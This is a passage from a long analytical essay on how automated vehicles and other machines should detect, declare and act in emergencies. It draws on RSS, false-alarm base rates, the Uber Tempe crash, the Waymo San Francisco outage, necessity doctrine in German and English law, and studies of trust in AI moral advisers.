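Cars that pass safely in neighbouring lanes are often close together, so RSS has a second safe distance, measured sideways. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, and the car must then make a "proper response". The response depends on which distance became too short last. If a car comes up behind another in its lane, the sideways distance was already too short, so the car must brake. If it drifts towards a vehicle that was already alongside, it must respond sideways.

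*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the result as a control envelope. A car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its limits, and a car that is too close must respond within a set reaction time. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds that RSS assigns responsibility for a crash to whoever failed to respond properly once the situation became unsafe. RSS therefore has a clear start, a prescribed action and a clear end. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that it can also prescribe harsh braking.

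Someone still has to use judgment to set the parameters. If the designer assumes that the rear car will brake at only 4 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows from 29 to 40 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calls the choice of such assumptions a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Long gaps are safer if everyone respects them, but in a crowded city other drivers will keep pulling into them.

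RSS's definition of a dangerous situation works well for deciding when a car should slow down, but it is too broad to identify emergencies. It includes following another car at less than the safe gap, which drivers on busy motorways do for miles. A machine that gained special permissions in every such situation would have them for much of the rush hour.

### Why most alarms would be false

A measured distance can be wrong, and emergencies are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate monitor will be false. Suppose one minute in 100,000 is an emergency, or about one minute in every 69 days of continuous operation. Suppose also that the monitor detects 99% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary minutes.

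In 100,000 minutes, the monitor will raise an average of 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. A fleet of 1,000 such machines running for 24 hours would encounter about 14 emergencies and raise about 1,440 false alarms.

The monitor already detects almost every emergency, so better detection would barely help. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, from one in 1,000 ordinary minutes to one in 100,000.

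Requiring a second monitor to confirm each alarm can reduce false alarms. If the second monitor is just as accurate and its errors are independent, joint false alarms fall to 0.1 per 100,000 minutes, and about 91% of joint alarms are right. But two monitors on one car tend to fail together, since the same glare or fog affects both. If the second repeats even a tenth of the first one's false alarms, only about 9% of joint alarms are right.

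### How sure should the machine be?

Whether a 1% chance of being right is good enough depends on what the machine does next. Let F be the extra harm from acting when there is no emergency, and M the extra harm from failing to act when there is one. Acting has the lower expected harm if the probability of an emergency, p, satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

Braking hard on a false alarm causes a jolt and a small risk of being hit from behind. If a missed emergency is 500 times as bad, the car should brake whenever the probability of an emergency is above 0.2%, so it should act even on an alarm that is right only 1% of the time.

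In the original brake-failure case, by contrast, if the brakes have really failed, staying in lane kills five people and mounting the pavement kills one, so missing the emergency means four more deaths (M = 4). If the brakes are fine, staying in lane kills nobody and mounting the pavement kills one person needlessly (F = 1). The car should therefore turn only if the probability that its brakes have failed is at least 20%. If it turned at every alarm and only one in 100 was genuine, it would kill 100 people on the pavement over 100 alarms, while ignoring them all would kill five.

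The 20% comes from the aggregative rule, which counts every death equally. Anyone who thinks it is worse to kill a bystander than to hit someone already in the car's path would require more certainty. No probability would be enough for someone who believes in an absolute constraint against harming uninvolved people.

A monitor that simply switches between "normal" and "emergency" is a poor design, because the same alarm can justify sounding the horn or braking without justifying anything that would injure a bystander. Canada's *Emergencies Act*, as Tanguay-Renaud describes it, similarly allows different measures in different types of emergency. In a "public welfare emergency", such as a flood or an epidemic, the government may use only a limited list of measures, but in a "war emergency" it may do whatever it reasonably believes to be necessary or advisable.

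Using the formula in the monitor still requires moral judgment, because F and M are judgments about harm. The formula also treats a false alarm as one more cost, which may be too simple. *Basic Challenges for Governance in Emergencies* distinguishes the risk that the evidence supports from the risk that actually exists. A machine has access only to the first. If it kills a pedestrian because excellent evidence wrongly indicated an emergency, it may have followed the best available policy, but the pedestrian was killed when there was no emergency.

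### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the car's automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

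The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the system's specifications allowed. The designers had relied on the human operator to take over in such cases, and had ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe. The operator had been looking down while a television programme streamed on her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

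IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. It delayed any planned braking for one second while alerting the operator. Smart Cities Dive also reports the delay and the alert.

The delay had a reasonable purpose. It filtered out false alarms, because a sensor glitch, unlike a pedestrian, usually disappears within a second. Too many false alarms can cause rear-end crashes or lead people to switch a system off. But at 39 mph, a car travels more than 17 metres in a second. If the car had started braking at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the danger, and the brakes had responded at once, it would have hit her at about 3 metres per second. If it had started a second later, it would have hit her at about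 16. The real brakes would have taken a moment to respond, so the first figure is too low, but the delay used up nearly all the available time.

Uber's ban on braking merely to soften a crash misunderstood what an emergency is. Sorell and Tanguay-Renaud both count situations where action can only reduce the harm, and Regulation 157 defines an emergency manoeuvre as one that avoids or mitigates a collision. Uber's system in effect required a way to avoid the collision completely. Once there was none, it behaved as though nothing useful could be done, although a slower impact is much easier to survive.

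The emergency was also avoidable. When the system first detected her, the car was about 100 metres away and could have stopped by braking at roughly 2 m/s², which passengers barely notice. It didn't because the system had no stable classification of her or prediction of where she was going. A monitor that slows the car whenever anything moves towards the car's path needs neither. The car can start braking gently while it checks the alarm, and release the brakes if the object disappears. Checking while acting is much harder with a swerve onto a pavement, because the car can't undo the harm once it has hit someone.

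The NTSB also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's built-in forward-collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. These systems would have been a second monitor with its own sensors and software. Uber made them available again after the crash.

### Seven thousand dark signals

In December 2025, a city-wide emergency in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's driverless taxis, whose system was designed to make each car careful. On Saturday the 20th, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out of action. Reports soon appeared of the taxis standing still and blocking traffic, and the company's own account largely confirms them.

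Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human that this is the safest choice. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. The delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The company paused its service, directed its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in stages.

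Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute from cars and normally get five. In a power cut they get 60, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last has to wait 15 minutes. Referring uncertain cases to a person therefore works very well as long as many machines don't need help at once for the same reason.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile phone networks failed too, and that a car that loses contact with its remote staff may be left without human help. In an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stationary cars could become obstacles. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

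No individual car was in an emergency by the six conditions. A car that waits at a dark junction is in little danger and endangers almost nobody. The harm came from hundreds of cars waiting, which a monitor can't detect if it checks only for collisions involving its own car. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi services could handle an earthquake. That seems reasonable, since an earthquake can cause power cuts and more serious problems as well.

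Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively without having to work out why the signals were dark.

### Emergencies that people declare

People have long declared emergencies to tell many others at once that circumstances have changed. Edinburgh Law School (2021) points out that whether the world mobilises against a disease outbreak depends heavily on whether someone labels it an emergency.

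The philosopher Giorgio Agamben holds that the only objective emergencies are declared ones. Tanguay-Renaud rejects this, since a flood can drown people whether or not a government announces it, and a government can announce an emergency that doesn't exist. He thinks a declaration instead changes the law that people live under. Those whose rights and duties are about to change need to know, and so do the courts and legislatures that are supposed to prevent abuse.

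Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights in a "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state may not suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. It may not suspend the right to life either, except for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war. It must tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what measures it has taken, why, and when they end. In *Cyprus v Turkey*, the European Commission of Human Rights held that a state cannot rely on Article 15 unless it has made some formal and public declaration.

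Under Article 15, a court can accept that there is an emergency and still reject the government's response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain suspended the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004, the House of Lords accepted that there was a public emergency but ruled that the detentions were not strictly required, partly because the government wasn't detaining British suspects who posed the same threat. A machine's designers could likewise separate the two questions. They could treat an alarm as evidence only of danger and require a separate check, for each exceptional action, that nothing milder would work.

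Under crisis standards of care, American hospitals may move from doing the best for each patient to doing the best they can for all patients with what they have. The usual scheme has three levels (conventional, contingency and crisis), and a state normally declares the last. Idaho did so in September 2021, when COVID-19 patients were filling its hospitals. A doctor who has to ration ventilators therefore doesn't also have to decide alone, at the bedside, whether crisis standards apply.

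Under a California law passed in 2024, emergency officials judge whether there is an emergency, and driverless vehicles only have to follow a map. Officials can send a manufacturer a geofencing message, which marks out an area on the map, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area. This suits a fire or a gas leak, but two minutes is far too long to help a car whose brakes have just failed.

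A declaration can also make the alarms from a car's own monitor more reliable. Suppose emergencies become a hundred times more common during a disaster, rising from one minute in 100,000 to one in 1,000. In 1,000 minutes, the monitor from the earlier example raises 0.99 true alarms and about one false one. With the same sensors, about half its alarms are now right, up from 1%.

### When someone cries wolf

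The same calculation shows why a false declaration of disaster is dangerous. If the machine accepts one, it will treat its alarms as 50% reliable when only 1% of them are right. In the brake-failure case, the car should turn onto the pavement if it is more than 20% sure that the alarm is right. A false declaration would put it above that threshold, and it would start killing bystanders in response to alarms that are nearly always wrong.

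People have many reasons to claim an emergency falsely, such as getting a faster journey or making a machine do something it normally refuses to do. False claims will become more common if they work. Suppose six in every 1,000 requests to a machine mention an emergency, and only one of the six is true. If people discover that mentioning an emergency gets them special treatment, and false claims rise from five to 99, only 1% of the claims are true. A machine therefore needs claims to be clear and hard to fake, as the insurance account of rescue also required.

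A machine should act on an unverified claim if doing so would cause little harm were the claim false. Ignoring all such claims would be cruel, because most people in real emergencies can't prove that they are in one. A stranger's word is enough for the machine to stop, call an ambulance, give first-aid instructions or alert a supervisor. Before it breaks into a building, it should have evidence from a source that the claimant doesn't control, such as a smoke detector. It should never injure somebody on the basis of a claim alone. This follows from the formula for p, since the extra harm F from a false alarm is close to nothing for a phone call and enormous for an injury.

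Governments make false or exaggerated claims too. *Basic Challenges for Governance in Emergencies* names Egypt and Syria among the states that justified harsh powers over their own populations by claiming for decades to face perpetual emergencies. Official messages to machines therefore need authentication, as well as some limit on what even a genuine official can order. A geofencing message that can only keep cars out of an area is fairly safe, although someone could still misuse it to keep cars away from a protest.

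### Who may start the state, and who may end it?

When an emergency lasts only seconds, as before a collision, nobody has time to declare it, so the machine has to start the emergency state itself. But people can decide beforehand what conditions trigger that state and what actions it permits, publish those rules, and make the machine keep a record that investigators can inspect. The public then gets advance notice and accountability afterwards, the two things Tanguay-Renaud wants from a declaration.

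A sensible monitor uses a lower threshold of required braking for ending the emergency state than for starting it. Suppose the car travelling at 20 m/s, 35 metres from an obstacle, brakes at 9 m/s². After half a second, it has slowed to 15.5 m/s with about 26 metres left, and it now needs only 4.6 m/s² to stop in time. Strictly speaking, the imminent collision risk is over. But if the car eased off to exactly that level, it would stop with its bumper against the obstacle, and a patch of oil would bring the emergency back. If the designer set the lower threshold at 3 m/s², the car would brake hard for about another half second.

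A human shouldn't always be able to end a machine's emergency response at once. Regulation 157 lets an automated driving system delay switching off until the collision risk has disappeared, since a driver who grabs the controls halfway through an emergency stop could make matters worse. The delay is acceptable because it lasts a second or two. In a hospital, an emergency may last for weeks, and a machine that people couldn't switch off for that long would be frightening.

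When an emergency lasts longer than a few minutes, a person should make the decision, preferably one who gains nothing from it. Sorell (2003) remarks in *Morality and emergency* that the agents responsible for public emergencies are defensibly partisan and that their powers are legitimately hard to control. Partisanship is less defensible in a driverless taxi company, because the company earns money while its service runs. In San Francisco, Waymo itself decided when to pause its service, after city officials had urged residents to stay off the streets.

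A time limit is the simplest protection against a state of emergency that never ends. A hospital robot's emergency powers might expire after twelve hours unless a named official who doesn't work for the hospital renews them, giving reasons each time. If nobody renews them, the robot returns to its ordinary rules. People could die as a result if the emergency is still going on, so the robot should give warning well before the deadline. But staff can usually notice and fix a missed deadline within minutes, whereas emergency powers that nobody remembers to end can last for years.

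The conditions can also keep a state of emergency going forever. If a designer defines a hospital emergency as "a patient will die within a week without a transplant", a large transplant centre may always be in one, because new patients meet the description before earlier ones recover or die. The time limit doesn't help much, since the official will find the condition met at every renewal. The designer would have to compare the number of such patients with the usual number, so that a factory explosion triggers an emergency but the normal caseload doesn't.

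## What does the law let a machine do when harm is unavoidable?

A machine that has correctly detected an emergency may still have only harmful options. Courts judge people in that position mainly through the defence of necessity. The defendant admits doing something the criminal law normally forbids, but argues that it wasn't a crime because it prevented something worse. The defence is easy to apply to someone who breaks a stranger's door to escape a fire, but much harder to apply to someone who kills.

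In 1884, an English court tried two shipwrecked sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, for murder. Expecting to starve along with their two companions, Dudley and Stephens had killed and eaten one of them, who they thought would soon die anyway. A rule that adds up lives would have allowed the killing, since one death is better than four. The court convicted them, though the Queen later reduced the death sentence to six months in prison.

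German lawyers discuss the same problem using the plank of Carneades, an ancient thought experiment. Two shipwrecked people reach a plank that can carry only one, and one kills the other to keep it. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (Schuster, 2023), the killing is unlawful, but the survivor goes unpunished. German law distinguishes justified acts, which are not wrong in the circumstances, from excused acts, which are wrong but for which the person isn't to blame.

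### Justified or excused?

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act that averts a present danger if the interest it protects "substantially outweighs" the one it harms. A railway switchman may therefore divert a runaway train into a flock of sheep to save people, but not into a few track workers to save many passengers, because on the prevailing view no number of lives outweighs another life.

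Section 35 of the German Criminal Code excuses people who kill to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them. This covers a shipwrecked person who pushes another off a plank to survive, but not a switchman who diverts a train and kills someone to save strangers. Most German academics would excuse the switchman under an unwritten rule, but its limits are unclear. In the late 1940s, some courts did not punish doctors who may have handed over a few patients to the Nazi killing programme to save the rest. The Federal Supreme Court has made no such decision since 1949.

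The difference between a justified and an excused killing matters to the victim, because nobody may forcibly resist a justified act. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) reports the legal scholar George Christie's argument that if turning the trolley were justified, the workman's family could not lawfully stop the person at the switch, and other people could hold the family back. If it were only excused, the family could intervene. An excuse therefore spares the killer punishment but leaves the victim's right intact.

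Section 34 doesn't justify killing Billy for his organs, since five lives don't outweigh his. As worded, section 35 might excuse a surgeon who killed him to save her own daughter, but she would still be acting unlawfully, and anyone could lawfully stop her.

### Programming a killing in advance

Santoni de Sio asks how the necessity doctrine applies to people who program vehicles. If necessity only excused people overwhelmed by fear, it could never cover a programmer, who writes the instruction calmly and long before the accident. The programmer needs a justification, and English and American courts have rarely accepted one for killing an innocent person.

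His main example of a permitted killing is *Re A*, an English case reported in 2001 about conjoined twins. Both would have died within months without surgery. The operation gave the stronger twin a 94% chance of survival but was certain to kill the weaker. The Court of Appeal authorised it. The weaker twin was preventing the other's survival, she would soon have died anyway, and judges had examined the evidence before the operation.

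Santoni de Sio imagines a similar case on the road. Six vehicles are about to fall off a bridge, killing everyone in them. A driverless car can save five of them only by pushing off the sixth, which is causing the pile-up and carries only a toddler. He thinks the programmer might have the same defence as the surgeons, but admits that no car could yet recognise such a situation. The permission is so narrow that he needs a contrived example to fit it.

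The brake-failure case doesn't come close to meeting those conditions, because the person on the pavement isn't causing the danger and would otherwise live. Santoni de Sio concludes that a car must not systematically hit people who would otherwise be uninvolved. It may, and perhaps must, damage property to protect people. In a 1974 American case, a court cleared a lorry driver who had damaged someone's property to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

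He finds further limits in the duties people owe each other. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), a crew threw 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that sailors who weren't needed to navigate had no right to put their own lives ahead of the passengers' lives. The judge also suggested that the crew might have had a defence if they had drawn lots. By analogy, a driverless bus shouldn't put the safety of an employee on board ahead of the passengers' safety. A manufacturer also has a duty to protect its customers, but it may not do so by endangering people outside the car.

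The car must then hit either the wall or the five pedestrians. Santoni de Sio thinks the duty to pedestrians is probably strict enough to require hitting the wall, but he doesn't want manufacturers to program cars to sacrifice their passengers. He would rather engineers and legislators design roads where the choice rarely arises. Such roads would help, but cars would still need instructions for what to do when their brakes fail.

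Lawyers also disagree about whether a machine should count victims' carelessness against them. An English court held a pedestrian 80% liable for his own injuries because he had crossed against the lights. That reduced his compensation, but drivers still had a duty to look out for careless pedestrians. Santoni de Sio therefore rejects any program that prefers to hit them. Schuster thinks it unfair for an uninvolved person to be harmed because drunk people recklessly ran across a road, and would count the drunk people's fault against them, but not a child's.

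Schuster would accept the responsibility discount in the Geisslinger planner, but Santoni de Sio would not. Santoni de Sio seems to have the better argument where the discount could decide who dies. A court hears the evidence before it reduces a pedestrian's compensation, whereas a car would have to judge his fault in a fraction of a second, and he couldn't appeal.

### Three German answers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law allowing its air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger aircraft that the hijackers meant to use as a weapon. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power because it violated the human dignity and right to life of the innocent people on board. This objection did not apply to the hijackers. The Court left open whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime.

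von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, quotes the Court's reason, that the state would be killing the passengers "as a means to save others". But they are not a means in Thomson's sense. If they vanished from the aircraft, shooting it down would protect the people on the ground just as well. The Court must have had a broader idea in mind, perhaps that the state may not treat innocent people's lives as something to trade. On that idea, a law ordering cars onto the pavement looks suspect too.

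In 2017, a government ethics commission issued rules for automated driving. Rule 8 states that real dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend too much on the situation for anyone to standardise or program an ethically unquestionable answer. Rule 9 bans distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and bans setting victims off against one another, but it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also forbids people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing uninvolved people.

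The third answer is a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, it sets three requirements for a vehicle's accident-avoidance system. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weight people by personal characteristics.

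### Do the German rules fit together?

The commission's rule 9 looks contradictory, since a car can hardly reduce the number of victims without comparing numbers. Von Ungern-Sternberg, who calls the findings "rather cryptic", reports that the commission condemned sacrificing one person to save several but accepted minimising deaths among people already in imminent danger. On that reading, a car that will hit one of two groups in its path may hit the smaller one, but may not swerve onto the pavement and hit a bystander instead.

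The 2021 law is compatible with this reading but doesn't require it. The law bans weighting people by personal characteristics, but the number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic, so the ban doesn't stop a car from counting. The duty to reduce harm might favour counting. But the three requirements include no special protection for uninvolved people, so a manufacturer has to look for that in the constitution and the criminal law.

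Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that a state may, but need not, prescribe the option with the fewest deaths. She thinks such a rule differs from the aircraft law because the state would be protecting road users, not attacking anyone. The difference seems small if the law would require the car to steer towards someone who was safe. But she also says that legislators may decide where a car is allowed to go, as they do with other traffic rules. If legislators want the fewest deaths within those limits, and the wall stands at the edge of the road, their choice settles the brake-failure case.

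| The car may never leave | Options that remain | What the car does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public traffic area, including pavements | All three | Mounts the pavement | 1 |
| The road | Lane or wall | Hits the wall | 2 |
| Its lane | Lane | Hits the pedestrians | 5 |

A narrower area makes accidents more predictable, so people know where they are safe, but it can lead to more deaths. Where each option would kill one person, von Ungern-Sternberg would use a random generator to choose, even if one of those people was the car's passenger.

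According to Schuster, many German authors think programming a car to swerve into an innocent pedestrian would be unlawful, no matter how many people it saved. The programmers might face prosecution for manslaughter, since they were under no acute pressure that could excuse them.

Schuster disagrees. He compares the programmer to someone in a panicking crowd who is pushed forward and must step on one of two people lying on the ground. The law can't forbid both steps. Telling a car to go straight is as much an act as telling it to turn, though leaving a switch alone may count as doing nothing. When the programmer writes the code, nobody is yet standing safely on a particular pavement, so everyone can benefit from a lower risk of death.

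The argument about lower risk would also support the survival lottery, as would Gogoll and Müller's defence of harm-minimising cars. Schuster rejects forced organ donation because it purposefully sacrifices someone, whereas he argues that the crash program also exists for its victim's benefit. But the lottery exists for everyone's benefit too, including its victims'. He therefore needs to find a difference in how the two schemes kill people, and the timing of the decision doesn't provide one.

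### The triage law that disappeared

In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that legislators had to protect disabled people from discrimination when intensive care ran short. Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. It required doctors to allocate treatment only by patients' current and short-term chances of survival, and not by age, disability or frailty. Two experienced doctors generally had to agree after examining the patients independently, so a machine could have advised but not replaced them.

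The criteria would have been hard to program. Schuster notes that age and frailty are widely regarded as risk factors for poor short-term survival. A program could leave both out to comply with the ban and still give old people low scores because of their test results.

Section 5c also prohibited taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. Schuster reaches the same conclusion from general criminal law. In his example, an 83-year-old is on the last ventilator when a 35-year-old father with a much better chance of survival arrives. Schuster argues that the older man has a secure legal position, because he has stopped competing for a place and he or his family will have stopped looking for another hospital. Calling the withdrawal an omission wouldn't change this, since a doctor's guilt shouldn't depend on how the ventilator works.

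On 23 September 2025, the Constitutional Court held that section 5c violated doctors' freedom to practise their profession and declared it void, as the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) records. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains that the Court found the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage, so it never decided whether the criteria themselves were constitutional. Two of the eight judges dissented. The ruling applies retroactively, as if the section had never existed.

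The duty to protect disabled people remains, and the states can now pass similar rules. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules immediately.

General criminal law still applies. According to Schuster, a doctor with two free ventilators and five new patients who need them equally urgently may choose whom to treat. The doctor may follow the medical societies' advice to save as many people as possible, but commits no crime by choosing differently. German criminal law would therefore probably allow a rule that allocates free ventilators to save as many people as possible. But if a machine took a patient off a ventilator to save someone else, the people responsible for the machine could face a homicide charge.

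### Rules beyond Germany

UN Regulation 157 avoids most dilemmas by limiting what the car may do. The car may swerve only if that is at least as safe as braking and won't hit anyone. Hölzer notes that it also must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. If the car can't meet these conditions, it has to brake, even if swerving into one person would save several. The regulation doesn't apply on city streets.

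The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, like the German law, bans weighting lives by personal characteristics. It also forbids giving people outside the vehicle a lower priority than people inside. This rules out a car that always protects its passengers but doesn't settle whether the five pedestrians outweigh the two passengers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Act doesn't specify what a vehicle should do when every option could kill someone. The comparison with a careful driver gives little guidance, because human drivers in such emergencies usually react by reflex. Schuster thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge these drivers unless the drivers' own negligence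 caused the danger.

### Should the car simply brake?

Hölzer proposes making braking the default in every crash scenario. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and in his own name. His technical reasons deserve an answer, even though a manufacturer would have an obvious interest in a simple rule that spared it from choosing victims.

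Braking keeps the car on a path that its sensors have been monitoring, and it reduces the force of any crash. A car that swerves may hit people it hasn't detected or whose reactions it can't predict, and if it leaves the road, it may lose grip or roll over. Current systems can't always count the people in front of them, so a car might swerve to save five people when there were only two. Hölzer adds that most such emergencies would probably begin with somebody breaking the law, and thinks it questionable to make law-abiding people bear the danger.

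Hölzer doesn't estimate how many more or fewer people would die if cars braked by default. Suppose that hard braking still leaves a 40% chance of killing a pedestrian ahead, while swerving into a lane that looks empty has a 10% chance of killing somebody the sensors missed. In 1,000 such emergencies, always braking would kill 400 people on average, 300 more than always swerving. But if the real risk from swerving were 50%, braking would save 100 lives. The case for the default is therefore strongest while cars are bad at predicting what a swerve will do, and Hölzer defends it only until they can manage that uncertainty.

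Braking as hard as possible can also hurt people behind the car, as Wang and colleagues' simulations showed. If braking is the default, the car should at least be allowed to adjust how hard it brakes. Schuster points out that even "straight ahead" is unclear on a bend, where the car could follow the road or carry on into a field.

A better default would be to brake unless the car has strong evidence that swerving is safer and won't hit anyone else, much as Regulation 157 already requires. This would avoid many of the 300 deaths in the example. Several people would still die when the only way to save them was to kill someone who was otherwise safe. If the brakes have failed completely, the car can't slow down, and keeping it in its lane would kill all five pedestrians, more than either of the other two options would.

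## What do people want from such machines, and how do language models answer?

If legislators asked the public to choose between such rules, the answers would probably depend on whether people imagined themselves in the car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online studies. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of people, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred for themselves cars that would protect their passengers at all costs.

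Gogoll and Müller wanted to solve this problem with a law requiring every car to minimise harm. But the participants disapproved of such a law too, and it would have made them less willing to buy a driverless car.

The best-known survey on the subject is the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, an online game in several languages. As LaCroix (2022) describes in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, players saw a series of unavoidable accidents, each with two possible outcomes, and chose the one they preferred. They might have to choose between passengers and pedestrians, or between people crossing legally and jaywalkers. By the time the results appeared, the game had collected nearly 40 million data points. Players around the world tended to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

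German law would forbid a car to act on the preference for the young. The preference for saving more people is an average over many different accidents. It may support an aggregative rule, but we can't infer from it whether players would let a car kill someone on the pavement who had been in no danger. Anyone with internet access could play, so countries with better access had more influence on the results.

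### Helping strangers and harming them

More recent research examines whom people trust, as well as what they would choose. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people living in the United Kingdom each read two cases in which someone could kill one person to save several. Before reading an adviser's recommendation, they gave their own view on a scale from −3 (definitely don't do it) to 3 (definitely do it). Their average answers were as follows.

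| What would save the larger group | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Moving oxygen away from one unconscious person on a damaged submarine | 1.27 |
| Redirecting poisonous gas into a hospital room with one person in it | 0.61 |
| Smothering a baby so that soldiers don't find people hiding in a cellar | −0.21 |
| Crashing into one motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up | −0.45 |

The gas case is almost the same as Thomson's case of the deflected fumes, and most people agreed with her that one may redirect the gas. The submarine case is closer to taking a patient off a ventilator. It drew the strongest support of any case, although Schuster thinks that German criminal law forbids doctors to do the equivalent. In the motorcyclist case, which matters most for cars, participants leaned slightly against saving the greater number. There was no consensus on any of these cases. In the baby and motorcyclist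 cases combined, 42% favoured the killing, 46% opposed it and the rest were unsure.

Half the participants read advice from human experts and half from AI advisers, with the same reasons in both versions. Advisers either recommended killing the one person because it would bring about better consequences, or advised against it because killing people is just wrong, even when it has good consequences. Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future, and would blame someone more for following their advice. In the baby and motorcyclist cases, they also trusted advisers less for recommending the killing. When Myers and Everett allowed for whether each participant agreed with the advice, recommending the killing reduced trust in all four cases.

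Their second study, with 1,030 participants, separated two parts of utilitarianism that an aggregative rule combines. The first is harming one person to save others, which they tested again with the baby and the motorcyclist. The second is helping people impartially, without favouring those close to you. In one example, a man has saved money for charity. He can give it to an effective charity that saves children's lives abroad, or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

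Participants were less utilitarian about helping than about killing. When asked about helping, 22% chose the impartial option, while 45% approved of killing one person to save more. They trusted advisers less for giving either kind of utilitarian advice. Disagreement with the advice explained all of this distrust for impartial helping, but for killing, some distrust remained even among people who would have done the same thing themselves.

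Myers and Everett also describe an earlier experiment on trust in political leaders during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 23,000 participants in 22 countries. People trusted leaders less if they supported harmful measures for the greater good, such as compulsory tracing devices, but more if they wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good instead of reserving it for their own citizens. An ambulance dispatch system is more like such a leader than like a friend, so the public may well want it to count everyone equally, but this doesn't mean they would accept a machine that kills one person to save five.

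Participants distrusted advisers who recommended killing more than those who didn't, but the difference was smaller for AI advisers than for human ones. One explanation is that people already expect machines to be utilitarian, and participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice. A machine that adds up lives may therefore lose less trust for doing so than a person would, although people trust machines less to begin with.

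### Does distrust stop people from following the advice?

Other findings are more favorable to machines. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to readers' dilemmas with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice in a direct choice. However, the dilemmas people send to a newspaper rarely involve deciding whom to kill.

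Distrust may also have little effect on decisions. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in how much they changed people's minds. In one of its four studies, participants decided, received advice and then decided again. Opposing advice made them much less likely to stick to their first choice, particularly if they had chosen to sacrifice someone for the greater good. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, reports that participants often refused to credit a robot adviser even when its advice matched their own thinking, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

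Results also depend on the case. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a warm tone helped a chatbot when little was at stake. In severe cases, participants credited a competent chatbot with more moral agency, especially if it gave utilitarian advice. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) objected in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* that the earlier research on humans had used only a small set of dilemmas and had not tested whether it matters that somebody dies. We should therefore be cautious about using people's ratings of imaginary advisers to predict how they would react to a real emergency machine.

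### Can language models sort casualties?

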